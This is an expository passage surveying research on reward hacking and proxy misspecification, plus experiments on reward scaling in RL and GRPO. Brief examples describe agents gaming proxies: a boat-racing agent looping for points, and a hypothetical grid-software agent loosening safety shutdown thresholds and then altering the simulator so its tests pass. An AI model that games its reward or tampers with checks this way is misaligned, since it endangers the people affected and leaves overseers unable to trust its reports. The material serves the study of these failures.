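A designer might instead look for a proxy that the agent can optimise to any extent without harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, so raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

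Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot chooses rooms without randomness, but hackable if it can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic half the time then earns more under the proxy than always cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 against 0), but less under the true reward (0.5 against 1).

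The failure is general, because two unhackable rewards must rank all policies in the same order unless one of them gives every policy the same return. When neither does, some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. A weighted coin toss at the start of each episode can choose between these two policies. As the weight on the better policy goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's return rises steadily from the lowest possible to the highest under each reward. Any other policy π therefore has the same return as the mixture with some weight a under the first reward, and with some weight b under the second. If a and b differed, a mixture with a weight between them would beat π under one reward and lose to it under the other, which would make the rewards hackable. So a equals b for every policy, and both rewards rank policies by this shared weight.

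The only unhackable proxies are therefore those that give every policy the same return, which makes them useless, and those that differ from the true reward only by order-preserving changes such as positive scaling and potential shaping. The coin toss requires a policy that remembers how the coin fell, but Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove the same result for policies without memory. The result also holds if the agent considers only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. Other unhackable proxies exist when the set of policies is finite, such as the deterministic policies in a finite environment.

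This is a very strict test. A proxy within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere will usually fail it, although the uniform bound keeps the regret small. The test also counts disagreements that an agent is unlikely to find, so Skalse, Howe and colleagues point out that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not discover how to solve climate change, so it matters little that the proxy would fail to reward this.

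### When the agent knows its reward may be wrong

An agent that suspects its reward is wrong might try to correct for the errors. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models these errors by giving each state a true reward between 0 and 1, which a corruption function turns into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower, so the robot always observes a reward of 1 there. The paper also models a real case, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly and lost every race.

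If any true reward and any corruption are possible, an agent cannot tell from the rewards it observes which behaviour is best. Suppose a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 when it bakes a cake. In one possible world, the true rewards are 0.8 for baking and 0 for showering. In another, they are 0.2 for baking and 1 for showering. The corruption also differs, so the robot observes the same rewards in both worlds. Always showering loses 0.8 per step in the first world, and always baking loses 0.8 per step in the second. Splitting its time equally loses an average of 0.4 per step in either world, which is the best the robot can do across the two.

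The general proof pairs every world with one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r. The agent observes the same rewards in both, so it behaves the same way, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Everitt and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The result shows that some assumption about the errors is necessary. They rejected the assumption that any error is small in every state, because all their examples violate it. Instead they assume that the designer can guarantee some states are free of corruption, and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. Even then, an agent that uses probabilities to compensate for possible corruption can suffer nearly the maximum regret.

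Under some conditions, an agent can reduce the harm from corrupt rewards by learning about rewards from richer data, such as human behaviour. It can also choose at random among states with high observed rewards, a method called quantilisation. If 1,000 states have high observed rewards and 10 of them are corrupt, an agent that chooses among them at random picks a corrupt state 1% of the time, while an agent that always picks the highest observed reward may pick a corrupt state every time.

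### Light and heavy tails under a KL penalty

How well a KL penalty contains reward errors depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. A normal distribution is light-tailed, while a distribution where this probability shrinks like 1/x³ is heavy-tailed.

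Suppose the average proxy reward is 0 under the starting policy. Take all responses with a proxy reward above some large number t and raise their combined probability to c/t. Each is worth more than t, so the average proxy reward rises by at least about c. The KL divergence from the starting policy is roughly

(c/t) log[(c/t) / P(U > t)]

With c = 1 and a heavy tail of P(U > t) = 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.08 at t = 100 and 0.002 at t = 10,000. The policy can therefore get the same extra reward with almost no divergence by relying on rarer, more extreme responses. With a light tail of P(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ, the divergence is 0.94 at t = 100 and 1.00 at t = 10,000, so it doesn't vanish.

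Because c can be any number, a heavy-tailed proxy allows arbitrarily high proxy rewards with almost no divergence from the starting policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting one cannot have a much higher true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster.

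Light-tailed errors can be harmless even if they are large. Suppose the true reward V and the error X are independent and normally distributed under the starting policy, with variances of 1 and 9. The best policy with penalty weight β raises the average V by 1/β and the average X by 9/β. True reward makes up only a tenth of the gain in proxy reward, but it still grows without limit as β shrinks. Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens whenever V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit.

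This result depends on the error X being independent of the quality V. In one of their examples, V has a standard normal distribution. X is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses, those with V between −1 and 1, and is 0 for all others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But the highest proxy rewards come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting ever more strictly for high U leaves the average V at no more than 1.

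To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. This suggests light tails, although they could not search every possible text. A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 cannot have a heavy-tailed reward.

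Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely to explain the reward hacking that other researchers have measured in RLHF. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is instead dependence between error and quality. Even with heavy tails, the low-divergence policies are only some of those that score highly on the proxy, and training might find others with high true reward. Capping the proxy prevents the problem but can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

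### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding progress towards a goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a task with three states:

- **The common state** has a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability, here 1%, and leads to the instrumental goal.
- **The instrumental goal** has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
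- **The terminal goal** has a large reward, here 100, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The best policy always tries to move on. On average, a full cycle takes 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, and earns a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step (99/102).

Suppose the proxy gives 5 at the instrumental goal instead of −1 and is otherwise correct. A full cycle earns an average of 105/102, or 1.03, per step, but staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any proxy reward above 0.99 there has the same effect.

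An error of about 2 is thus enough to cause an average regret of 1.97 per step in a task with rewards from −1 to 100. This is consistent with the uniform bound, which limits the regret for average rewards to twice the largest error, or about 4. The error is small compared with the reward of 100 but large compared with the 0.97 per step that the best policy earns.

Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because, without discounting, it gives no reward for staying in a state, whereas the faulty proxy rewards the agent again on every step. Marklund and colleagues prove that blending even a small fixed share of a state's long-term value into its reward produces the worst policy if the terminal reward is large enough and the agent can reach it only rarely. With a 10% share, a terminal reward above 900 and a success probability below 1 in 30 suffice.

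Reward learning can produce this blend. A person may choose vegetables over ice cream for their health, and a program that assumes people choose only what they enjoy will infer that they like vegetables. A similar error occurs when people compare single steps by what they expect to follow, but the learning method assumes they judge only immediate rewards. Given unlimited data covering all the states, the method then learns the long-term value function, plus a constant, instead of the reward function.

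A similar failure occurred in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward had to use a ladder to get a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. However, Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for the three-state task, and they expect their exact definition of blending to be too restrictive for real settings. The mechanism also requires a state that the agent can occupy repeatedly for reward and a real goal that is hard to revisit, so it does not apply when the agent receives a single reward at the end of each response.

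### How much information a safe reward needs

Most of the results so far show that a bad proxy or a bad world exists. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the stronger claim that, under certain assumptions, any proxy that contains too little information about the designer's preferences leads to poor outcomes on average.

The model concerns consequentialist rewards, which depend on the outcome but not on how the agent achieved it. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The main theorem makes two strong assumptions about the true reward. Its values for different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and those values are independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

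Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between two reference values. The contemporary value is the best average true reward that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. Such a policy is typically useless but harmless, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and lies still. The primordial value is the best average true reward from fully optimising a goal unrelated to the designer's preferences. They expect this value to be much lower, because a highly capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal.

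The theorem states that a proxy r̂ can reach the threshold only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × d(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward r*. On the right, p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, that an agent aiming for any one outcome could achieve it. V̄ is the primordial value, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward behind it. d(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with probabilities a and b.

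A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The outcomes are divided at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will be achievable. The agent will pick the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in many groups. For the result to be safe half the time, the proxy needs an average of at least 2.3 bits of information per group, or about 2,300 bits in total. With a billion groups, it needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A human's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 billion comparisons.

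The theorem concerns average performance, so pointing out that worst cases are rare does not directly answer it. Its weak point is the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are unrelated. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into known clusters that share a reward, and they argue that the number of bits could still be enormous. But the clusters remain independent of one another, and real preferences have much more structure. Someone who objects to blackouts, for example, objects to them in almost every possible future. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

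In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could patch either fault after noticing it. The paper accepts that no single failure is inevitable, but the concern is that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

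Limiting the agent's capability can make the same kind of proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, in which a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies. If some of those policies are better than others in the actual environment, then even with a tiny information budget, some proxy beats the contemporary value at some level of optimisation pressure.

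The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests why a small amount of optimisation can help. When the optimisation pressure (1/β) is very low, true reward changes by approximately that pressure times the covariance between proxy and true reward under the starting policy. Light optimisation therefore helps if the two rewards tend to rise together, even if their highest points are far apart. With the railway proxy, for example, true reward rose to 0.89 before collapsing. However, the theorem doesn't show how to find the right pressure or guarantee that every proxy will help.

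The results also assume that the designer never updates the reward. Feedback during deployment could reduce the information needed at the start. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such feedback would prevent catastrophe, and whether a model that no longer learns after training behaves as if it were still maximising a fixed reward.

### Telling a disappointment from a catastrophe

An agent that does a lot of good can still have high regret if the best policy would have done far more. Hackability doesn't measure harm at all. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose a scale with two different reference points. The baseline value V∅ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the expected return of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences and comes from the simplest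 possible probability distribution, the one with the shortest description as a computer program. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V∅

In their example, a human has been moving through a grid towards a desirable location and will continue to do so without the agent. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that achieves 3.9 has lost half of that difference, so its performance is 0.5-catastrophic. The difference represents much more in a complex world such as *Minecraft*, where a player may have spent years building a city and a random arrangement of blocks would almost certainly contain no buildings. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the baseline, but only slightly.

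The *Minecraft* argument is informal, and the definition makes sense only when the baseline is above the orthogonal value. The definition also does not measure how often trained agents cause catastrophes. Its advantage is that the lower reference point does not depend on guesses about what a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal would do. An early version of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* used a reference point that did depend on such guesses, which Marklund and colleagues now call "problematic". In the model behind the information bound, changing the reference point does not affect the average, because every outcome has the same expected reward and any choice unrelated to the designer's preferences therefore earns that amount.

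## Experiments on reward scale in games and simulated control

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy. It doesn't affect learning either in Q-learning with a table of estimates that starts at zero. Every estimate is that constant times what it would have been, so the same action has the highest estimate at every step. Reward scale does affect learning with neural networks, because the size of their initial weights and their step size are set in advance and don't scale with the rewards.

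### How reward scale affects a network's updates

A value network usually ends in a linear layer, so its estimate is a weighted sum of features that the lower layers compute. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and a target, such as the Q-learning target.

The smallest example is a network with a lower weight θ, which produces a feature, and a top weight w, which multiplies it, so the estimate is wθ. If both weights are 1 and the target is 1.1, the error is 0.1, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 moves θ by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.001. If all the rewards are 100 times larger, the target becomes 110, and a network that fits equally well has w = 100 and an error of 10. Gradient descent then moves θ by 0.01 × 10 × 100 = 10, and the estimate jumps from 100 to about 1,100. If the rewards are instead 100 times smaller than the originals, θ moves by only a ten-millionth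 and the network barely learns.

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, derived the general rule. Updates to the last layer grow in proportion to the targets, which is appropriate because its weights have to grow too. Updates to the lower layers grow with the square of the targets, so doubling the targets quadruples them for no useful reason.

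Reward scale also changes the balance between losses. Many policy-gradient agents use one network for both the policy and the value function and add the two losses. If rewards grow tenfold, the value loss's gradient in the shared layers grows about 100-fold, while the policy loss's gradient grows tenfold, or not at all if the algorithm standardises its advantages. The shared layers then learn mostly features useful for predicting value.

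Gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a threshold, prevents huge steps but can make this imbalance worse. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the policy gradient has length 0.5 and the value gradient has length 50. If the two are roughly perpendicular, clipping divides both by about 100, which reduces the policy gradient's length to about 0.005. Clipping has no effect when rewards are small.

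### What Adam cancels

Most deep reinforcement learning agents use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Its update is

step = η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by 100 multiplies both m and √v by 100, so the factor cancels.

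The cancellation fails when gradients are not much larger than ε. If ε is 0.001, a steady gradient of 0.1 produces 99% of the full step, but one of 0.00001 produces only 1%. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, measured this on 12 Atari games with the same ε. Losses above about 1 produced updates of similar size, and smaller losses produced smaller updates.

Adam also can't restore the balance between two losses that share a weight, because it receives only their summed gradient. It is slow to recover from an unusually large gradient. With the usual settings, a single gradient 1,000 times the normal size raises the divisor Adam applies to later gradients to about 32 times its normal value, and the divisor takes over 5,000 updates to fall to twice normal. Because Adam limits how far each weight moves per update, a network whose estimates start near zero also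 needs many more updates when its targets are in the thousands.

Still, the agent's performance depends heavily on the Adam optimizer. When Schaul and colleagues replaced Adam with plain gradient descent in a similar agent, performance stayed close to random at every learning rate they tried.

### Rescaling rewards for simulated robots

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested how reward scale affects Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains one network to estimate action values and another to choose the action with the highest estimate. They multiplied all rewards by a constant in two simulated tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner has to move forward, and in Hopper, a less stable one-legged robot has to hop. They ran each setting with five random seeds, with and without layer normalisation, which standardises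 the signals inside each layer of a network.

Very small reward multipliers badly hurt performance in both tasks, and in HalfCheetah the agent failed to learn at multipliers below 0.01. Multipliers of 1 or 10 often worked well, although earlier papers had commonly used 0.1. The best multiplier differed between tasks. Layer normalisation changed the effect of a given multiplier, which Henderson and colleagues took as a sign that the problem comes from deep networks and gradient-based training. The penalty they placed on large weights in the value network may also contribute, because it doesn't shrink with the rewards, whereas a multiplier of 0.01 cuts the squared value error by a factor of 10,000.

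Experiments with five seeds can establish only large effects. In the same paper, DDPG's average return on HalfCheetah at the default settings was 5,037, with a 95% confidence interval from 3,664 to 6,574. Henderson and colleagues also ran another algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly. The evidence that tiny multipliers fail is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking of moderate multipliers.

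### Reward clipping in Atari games

The standard test for game-playing agents is a set of 57 Atari games. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists high scores ranging from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. In 2015 the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a deep network, learned many of these games using the same settings. Its designers made this possible by clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

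Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 is harmless in Pong, where they never fall outside that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, and van Hasselt and colleagues give the value of a pellet as 25, but clipping reduces both to a reward of 1. Eating five pellets therefore earns the agent five times as much reward as eating the ghost, although it adds only 125 points to the score. Since most nonzero rewards in these games are larger than 1 in size, the agent in effect maximises how often it scores rather than how many points it gets.

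Unlike multiplying rewards by a constant, clipping them changes the goal. Schaul and colleagues note that clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve. It works in many others because agents that score often usually also earn a high total.

### Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to train on the real scores without choosing a new step size for each game. Their method, Pop-Art, normalises the value targets instead of clipping the rewards. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". The network's last layer produces a normalised estimate, Wh + b, where h is the vector of features from the layers below. The actual value estimate is

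V = σ(Wh + b) + μ

where μ and σ are running estimates of the targets' mean and standard deviation. For each new target Y, the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates the running averages of Y and Y² with a step size β, and from them computes μ_new and σ_new.
2. It replaces W with (σ/σ_new)W and b with (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.
3. It takes a gradient step that moves the normalised estimate towards (Y − μ_new)/σ_new.

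The second step keeps the network's value estimates the same when μ and σ change. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1 and the value estimate for some state is 5. If larger targets raise μ to 20 and σ to 10, an unadjusted network would estimate 10 × 5 + 20 = 70. The adjustment changes the normalised estimate from 5 to −1.5, which keeps the value estimate at 10 × (−1.5) + 20 = 5.

Updating the scale before the gradient step also limits the damage from a sudden large target. However large the reward, the normalised target cannot exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size, which is about 100 for β = 0.0001. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that, with plain gradient descent, Pop-Art is equivalent to training the original network but dividing the lower layers' updates by σ², which cancels the quadratic growth of those updates with reward scale.

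A small prediction task showed that both parts of Pop-Art matter. A network learned to output the values of binary numbers up to 1,023, but every thousandth example had the value 65,535. Plain gradient descent needed a small step size to stay stable when these large values appeared, and it hardly improved between them. Normalisation alone allowed a step size ten times larger, but each large value disrupted the estimates for the smaller numbers. Pop-Art used the larger step size without that disruption and had much lower error.

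On the Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, with clipped rewards, with raw rewards, and with raw rewards plus Pop-Art. They measured the median gradient length in each game. The range covering 95% of games spanned more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards and almost four with clipped rewards. With Pop-Art, it ran from about 1 to 20, so one step size could suit nearly every game.

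The scores were more mixed. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. Its median advantage, relative to human performance, was only 0.4 percentage points, and its mean advantage was 34. It scored much higher in Gopher and Centipede, and in Frostbite it raised the agent from less than half of human performance to near human level. In Ms. Pac-Man the agent learned to hunt ghosts. Scores were substantially worse in Video Pinball and Star Gunner.

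In Time Pilot, a more faithful reward led to a lower score. The Pop-Art agent, trained on unclipped rewards, learned to destroy a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues point to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. Clipping the reward happened to compensate for this.

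### Which quantity to normalise

Schaul and colleagues looked for a simpler method and began with four tempting fixes that fail:

- **Dividing rewards by their standard deviation** ignores offsets. Rewards that alternate between 0 and 1 have the same standard deviation as rewards that alternate between 100 and 101, but with γ = 0.99 the returns are around 50 in one case and 10,050 in the other.
- **Dividing returns by their standard deviation** ignores their order. Returns that rise smoothly are easier to predict than the same returns in a random order.
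- **Dividing returns by the time horizon, 1/(1 − γ),** usually shrinks them too much, because typical errors grow more slowly than the largest possible error.
- **Clipping rewards** changes the task.

Their alternative, return-based scaling, divides the temporal-difference error by σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) E[G²]

Here R is the reward, and the discount γ varies because it drops to zero at the end of an episode. Suppose every reward is 1, episodes last 100 steps and there is no other discounting. The rewards then have a standard deviation of zero, but σ is about 5.8. The formula uses rewards and returns instead of the agent's recent errors because dividing by those errors would amplify the remaining noise as predictions improved.

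Schaul and colleagues trained an agent on all 57 games for a billion frames each, with one run per game. Return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to an agent with a single value estimate, probably because Adam and earlier tuning already handled the scale. They also tested an agent whose shared network had ten separate outputs, one for each combination of five discount factors with clipped or raw rewards. The unscaled losses of these outputs typically differed about 100-fold between discount factors, and by even more between clipped and raw rewards. Scaling each output separately greatly improved this agent's performance, which is consistent with Adam being unable to balance losses that share weights.

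Among the methods compared for the single-output agent, reward clipping had the best average score, even though it trains the agent toward the wrong goal. In Asterix, the score counter resets to zero at one million, which the agent receives as a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's running averages changed sharply in response, and its performance repeatedly collapsed. Return-based scaling, which uses statistics from the whole of training, stayed stable.

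Normalisation doesn't always help in control tasks either. For *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots while varying over 50 design choices. Normalising value targets was crucial for HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly for Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. They suspected that this normalisation changes how fast the value network learns. Standardising advantages within each batch made little difference, and gradient clipping helped slightly at every threshold they tried.

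### Limiting the effect of large values

Some later methods limit the effect of a large number instead of estimating the right scale. Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) did this for the policy in *Muesli*. Part of their update moves the policy towards a target that multiplies each action's old probability by exp(A), where A is the action's estimated advantage, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. As under a KL penalty, scale acts as an inverse temperature. An advantage of 0.01 raises an action's weight by 1%, but the same advantage multiplied by 1,000 raises it 22,000-fold. Muesli clips A to between −1 and 1, so the target can shift at most 46% of the total probability in one update.

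Hessel and colleagues tested the Muesli agent on two Atari games, Beam Rider and Gravitar, multiplying its advantages by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. When the advantages were clipped, performance hardly changed. Without clipping, it dropped quickly at factors of 100 or more. Because the experiment rescaled the advantages and not the rewards, it tests only the policy update, not Muesli's value and reward predictions, which rely on transformed targets.

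A common transformation is symlog, which Sullivan and colleagues write as

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

The symlog function turns 10 into 2.4 and 1,000,000 into 13.8, and leaves values near zero almost unchanged. The network predicts the transformed number, and the agent converts the prediction back to the original scale.

Categorical targets reduce the effect of reward scale further. The network predicts probabilities for a row of fixed values, or bins, and its estimate is the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities. Two-hot encoding turns a target of 2.4 into 60% on the bin at 2 and 40% on the bin at 3. The gradient for each bin's output is the predicted probability minus the target probability, times a constant, so a huge reward can't produce a huge gradient at these outputs. The bins still need to cover the range of the targets.

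*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) combined these ideas in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and performs well on many kinds of tasks with the same settings. It uses two-hot targets with symlog-style spacing for both rewards and values. It also scales returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, so rare extremes affect the scale less.

Sullivan and colleagues tested whether these techniques also help PPO. On Atari with raw rewards, using all the techniques together recovered most of the performance that PPO achieves with clipping, and symlog accounted for most of the improvement. With clipped rewards, PPO did about as well without the techniques as with them. On 35 control tasks whose returns already ran from 0 to 1,000, the techniques made PPO perform worse.

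Two-hot encoding hurt PPO even when combined with symlog. One possible reason is that the same bins had to cover every game. For raw Atari rewards without symlog, Sullivan and colleagues spread 255 bins from −15,000 to 15,000, so neighbouring bins were about 118 points apart.

### Recent evidence

Reward scale and offset still cause failures. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added 100 to every reward in simulated control tasks that never end. In theory, this offset is harmless in such tasks, but with γ = 0.99 it adds 10,000 to every value the network has to learn, and the differences in value between actions are tiny by comparison. Performance collapsed in almost every combination of task and algorithm.

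Schaul and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in Skiing, which gives a large negative reward at every step. A value network whose output started near zero could take 500 million frames to learn even the average value. Learning was faster when the output started at the average return, and the agent passed human performance in under 2 billion frames.

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplied rewards by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 in Catch, a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle under a falling ball. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches perfect play. At a factor of 1,000, A2C, a basic policy-gradient method, scored 0.002, and adding Pop-Art raised this to 0.996. At the smallest factors, A2C scored close to 0 with or without Pop-Art.

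Luo mainly studied Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search rather than designed by people. It scored at least 0.8 across the whole range. Disco103 keeps a memory of earlier updates. When Luo reset this memory after every update, the rule reached 0.8 only at factors from 1 to 1,000, so the memory seems to help it adapt to small rewards. In a simplified version of Breakout, the rule kept its performance at all five scales tested even without the memory, so sensitivity to scale also depends on the task.

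Normalising rewards can also harm learning. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trained agents to maximise empowerment, a measure of how much influence they have over their future. Normalising this reward throughout training made little difference in continuous control tasks. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game with crafting, it significantly lowered the empowerment agents achieved, as estimated by a trained classifier. Varying the amount of normalisation on a schedule during training worked better there.

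## Experiments on reward scale in language-model training

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes GRPO's advantages independent of the overall reward scale. But the standard deviation differs from prompt to prompt, so the division also changes how much each prompt counts.

### How the division reweights prompts

GRPO subtracts the mean reward for a prompt's responses from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation. If rewards are 1 or 0 and seven of eight responses are right, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division roughly triples the size of the learning signal. If four are right, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the division doubles it. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

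| Group | GRPO, right | GRPO, wrong | Dr. GRPO, right | Dr. GRPO, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 right, 1 wrong | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 4 right, 4 wrong | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The division multiplies the advantages by about 3 in the lopsided group but only by 2 in the even one.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the effect on the update. Let μ be the share of right responses in the group. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation σ is √(μ(1 − μ)). Let s₊ be the average of ∇ log π over the right responses and s₋ the average over the wrong ones. Each right response has an advantage of (1 − μ)/σ and each wrong one −μ/σ, so the average update is

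μ(1 − μ)/σ × s₊ − (1 − μ)μ/σ × s₋ = σ(s₊ − s₋)

because μ(1 − μ) equals σ². Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Without the division, the update is σ²(s₊ − s₋). If s₊ − s₋ is the same for both prompts, the lopsided group's update is 66% as large as the even group's under GRPO and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. An even split therefore has the most influence under both methods, but its lead is smaller under GRPO.

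### What each method maximises

Let p be the policy's true success rate on a prompt. Subtracting the group mean leaves the average update pointing along ∇p, the direction that raises p fastest, so Dr. GRPO climbs p itself. In a large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), so GRPO's average update is close to

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2 arcsin(√p)]

The two sides are equal because the derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO therefore follows the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p), a result Bay and Yearick credit to Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

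The GRPO and Dr. GRPO objectives are both highest when the model solves every prompt every time. They weight prompts differently, which matters when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another. Raising a prompt's success rate from 0% to 10% adds 0.64 to GRPO's objective, while raising it from 45% to 55% adds 0.20. Either change adds 0.10 to Dr. GRPO's objective. GRPO's weight on a small improvement is 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This weight is 2 for a prompt the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time.

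Dr. GRPO removes this weighting to correct what its designers considered a bias. Whether it is a fault depends on the aim. A designer who wants the highest average accuracy should prefer p, but one who wants progress on the hardest problems may prefer GRPO's weighting.

### What small groups change

Designers often use groups of 8 or 16, which are too small for the arcsine formula to be accurate on very hard or very easy prompts. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight contain only wrong responses and produce no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that GRPO's average update on such a prompt is 54% of its value for large groups.

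They applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with success rates measured from 64 attempts each by a Llama model. In large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 24.7% of the total update size under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%, so the reweighting was much milder. With groups of eight, an average of 44% of the problems would give no update because all eight attempts would succeed or all eight would fail. Another method, DAPO, discards these groups and samples replacements.

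Instead of a language model, the simulation used a single adjustable parameter for each of 6,000 prompts. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, GRPO reached an average success rate of 99% and Dr. GRPO reached 88%. Some of this gap may come from step size. Because σ is never more than 0.5, GRPO's updates are at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's at the same learning rate.

Discarding unanimous groups also distorts the group mean. For the prompt with a 5% success rate, mixed groups average a 15% success rate, because each contains at least one success. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that right responses to hard prompts therefore get too small an advantage in mixed groups, and wrong responses to easy prompts get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation does not fix this. A right response to the 5% prompt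 would have an advantage of 4.36 if GRPO used the true success rate, but the most it can get in a group of eight is 2.65.

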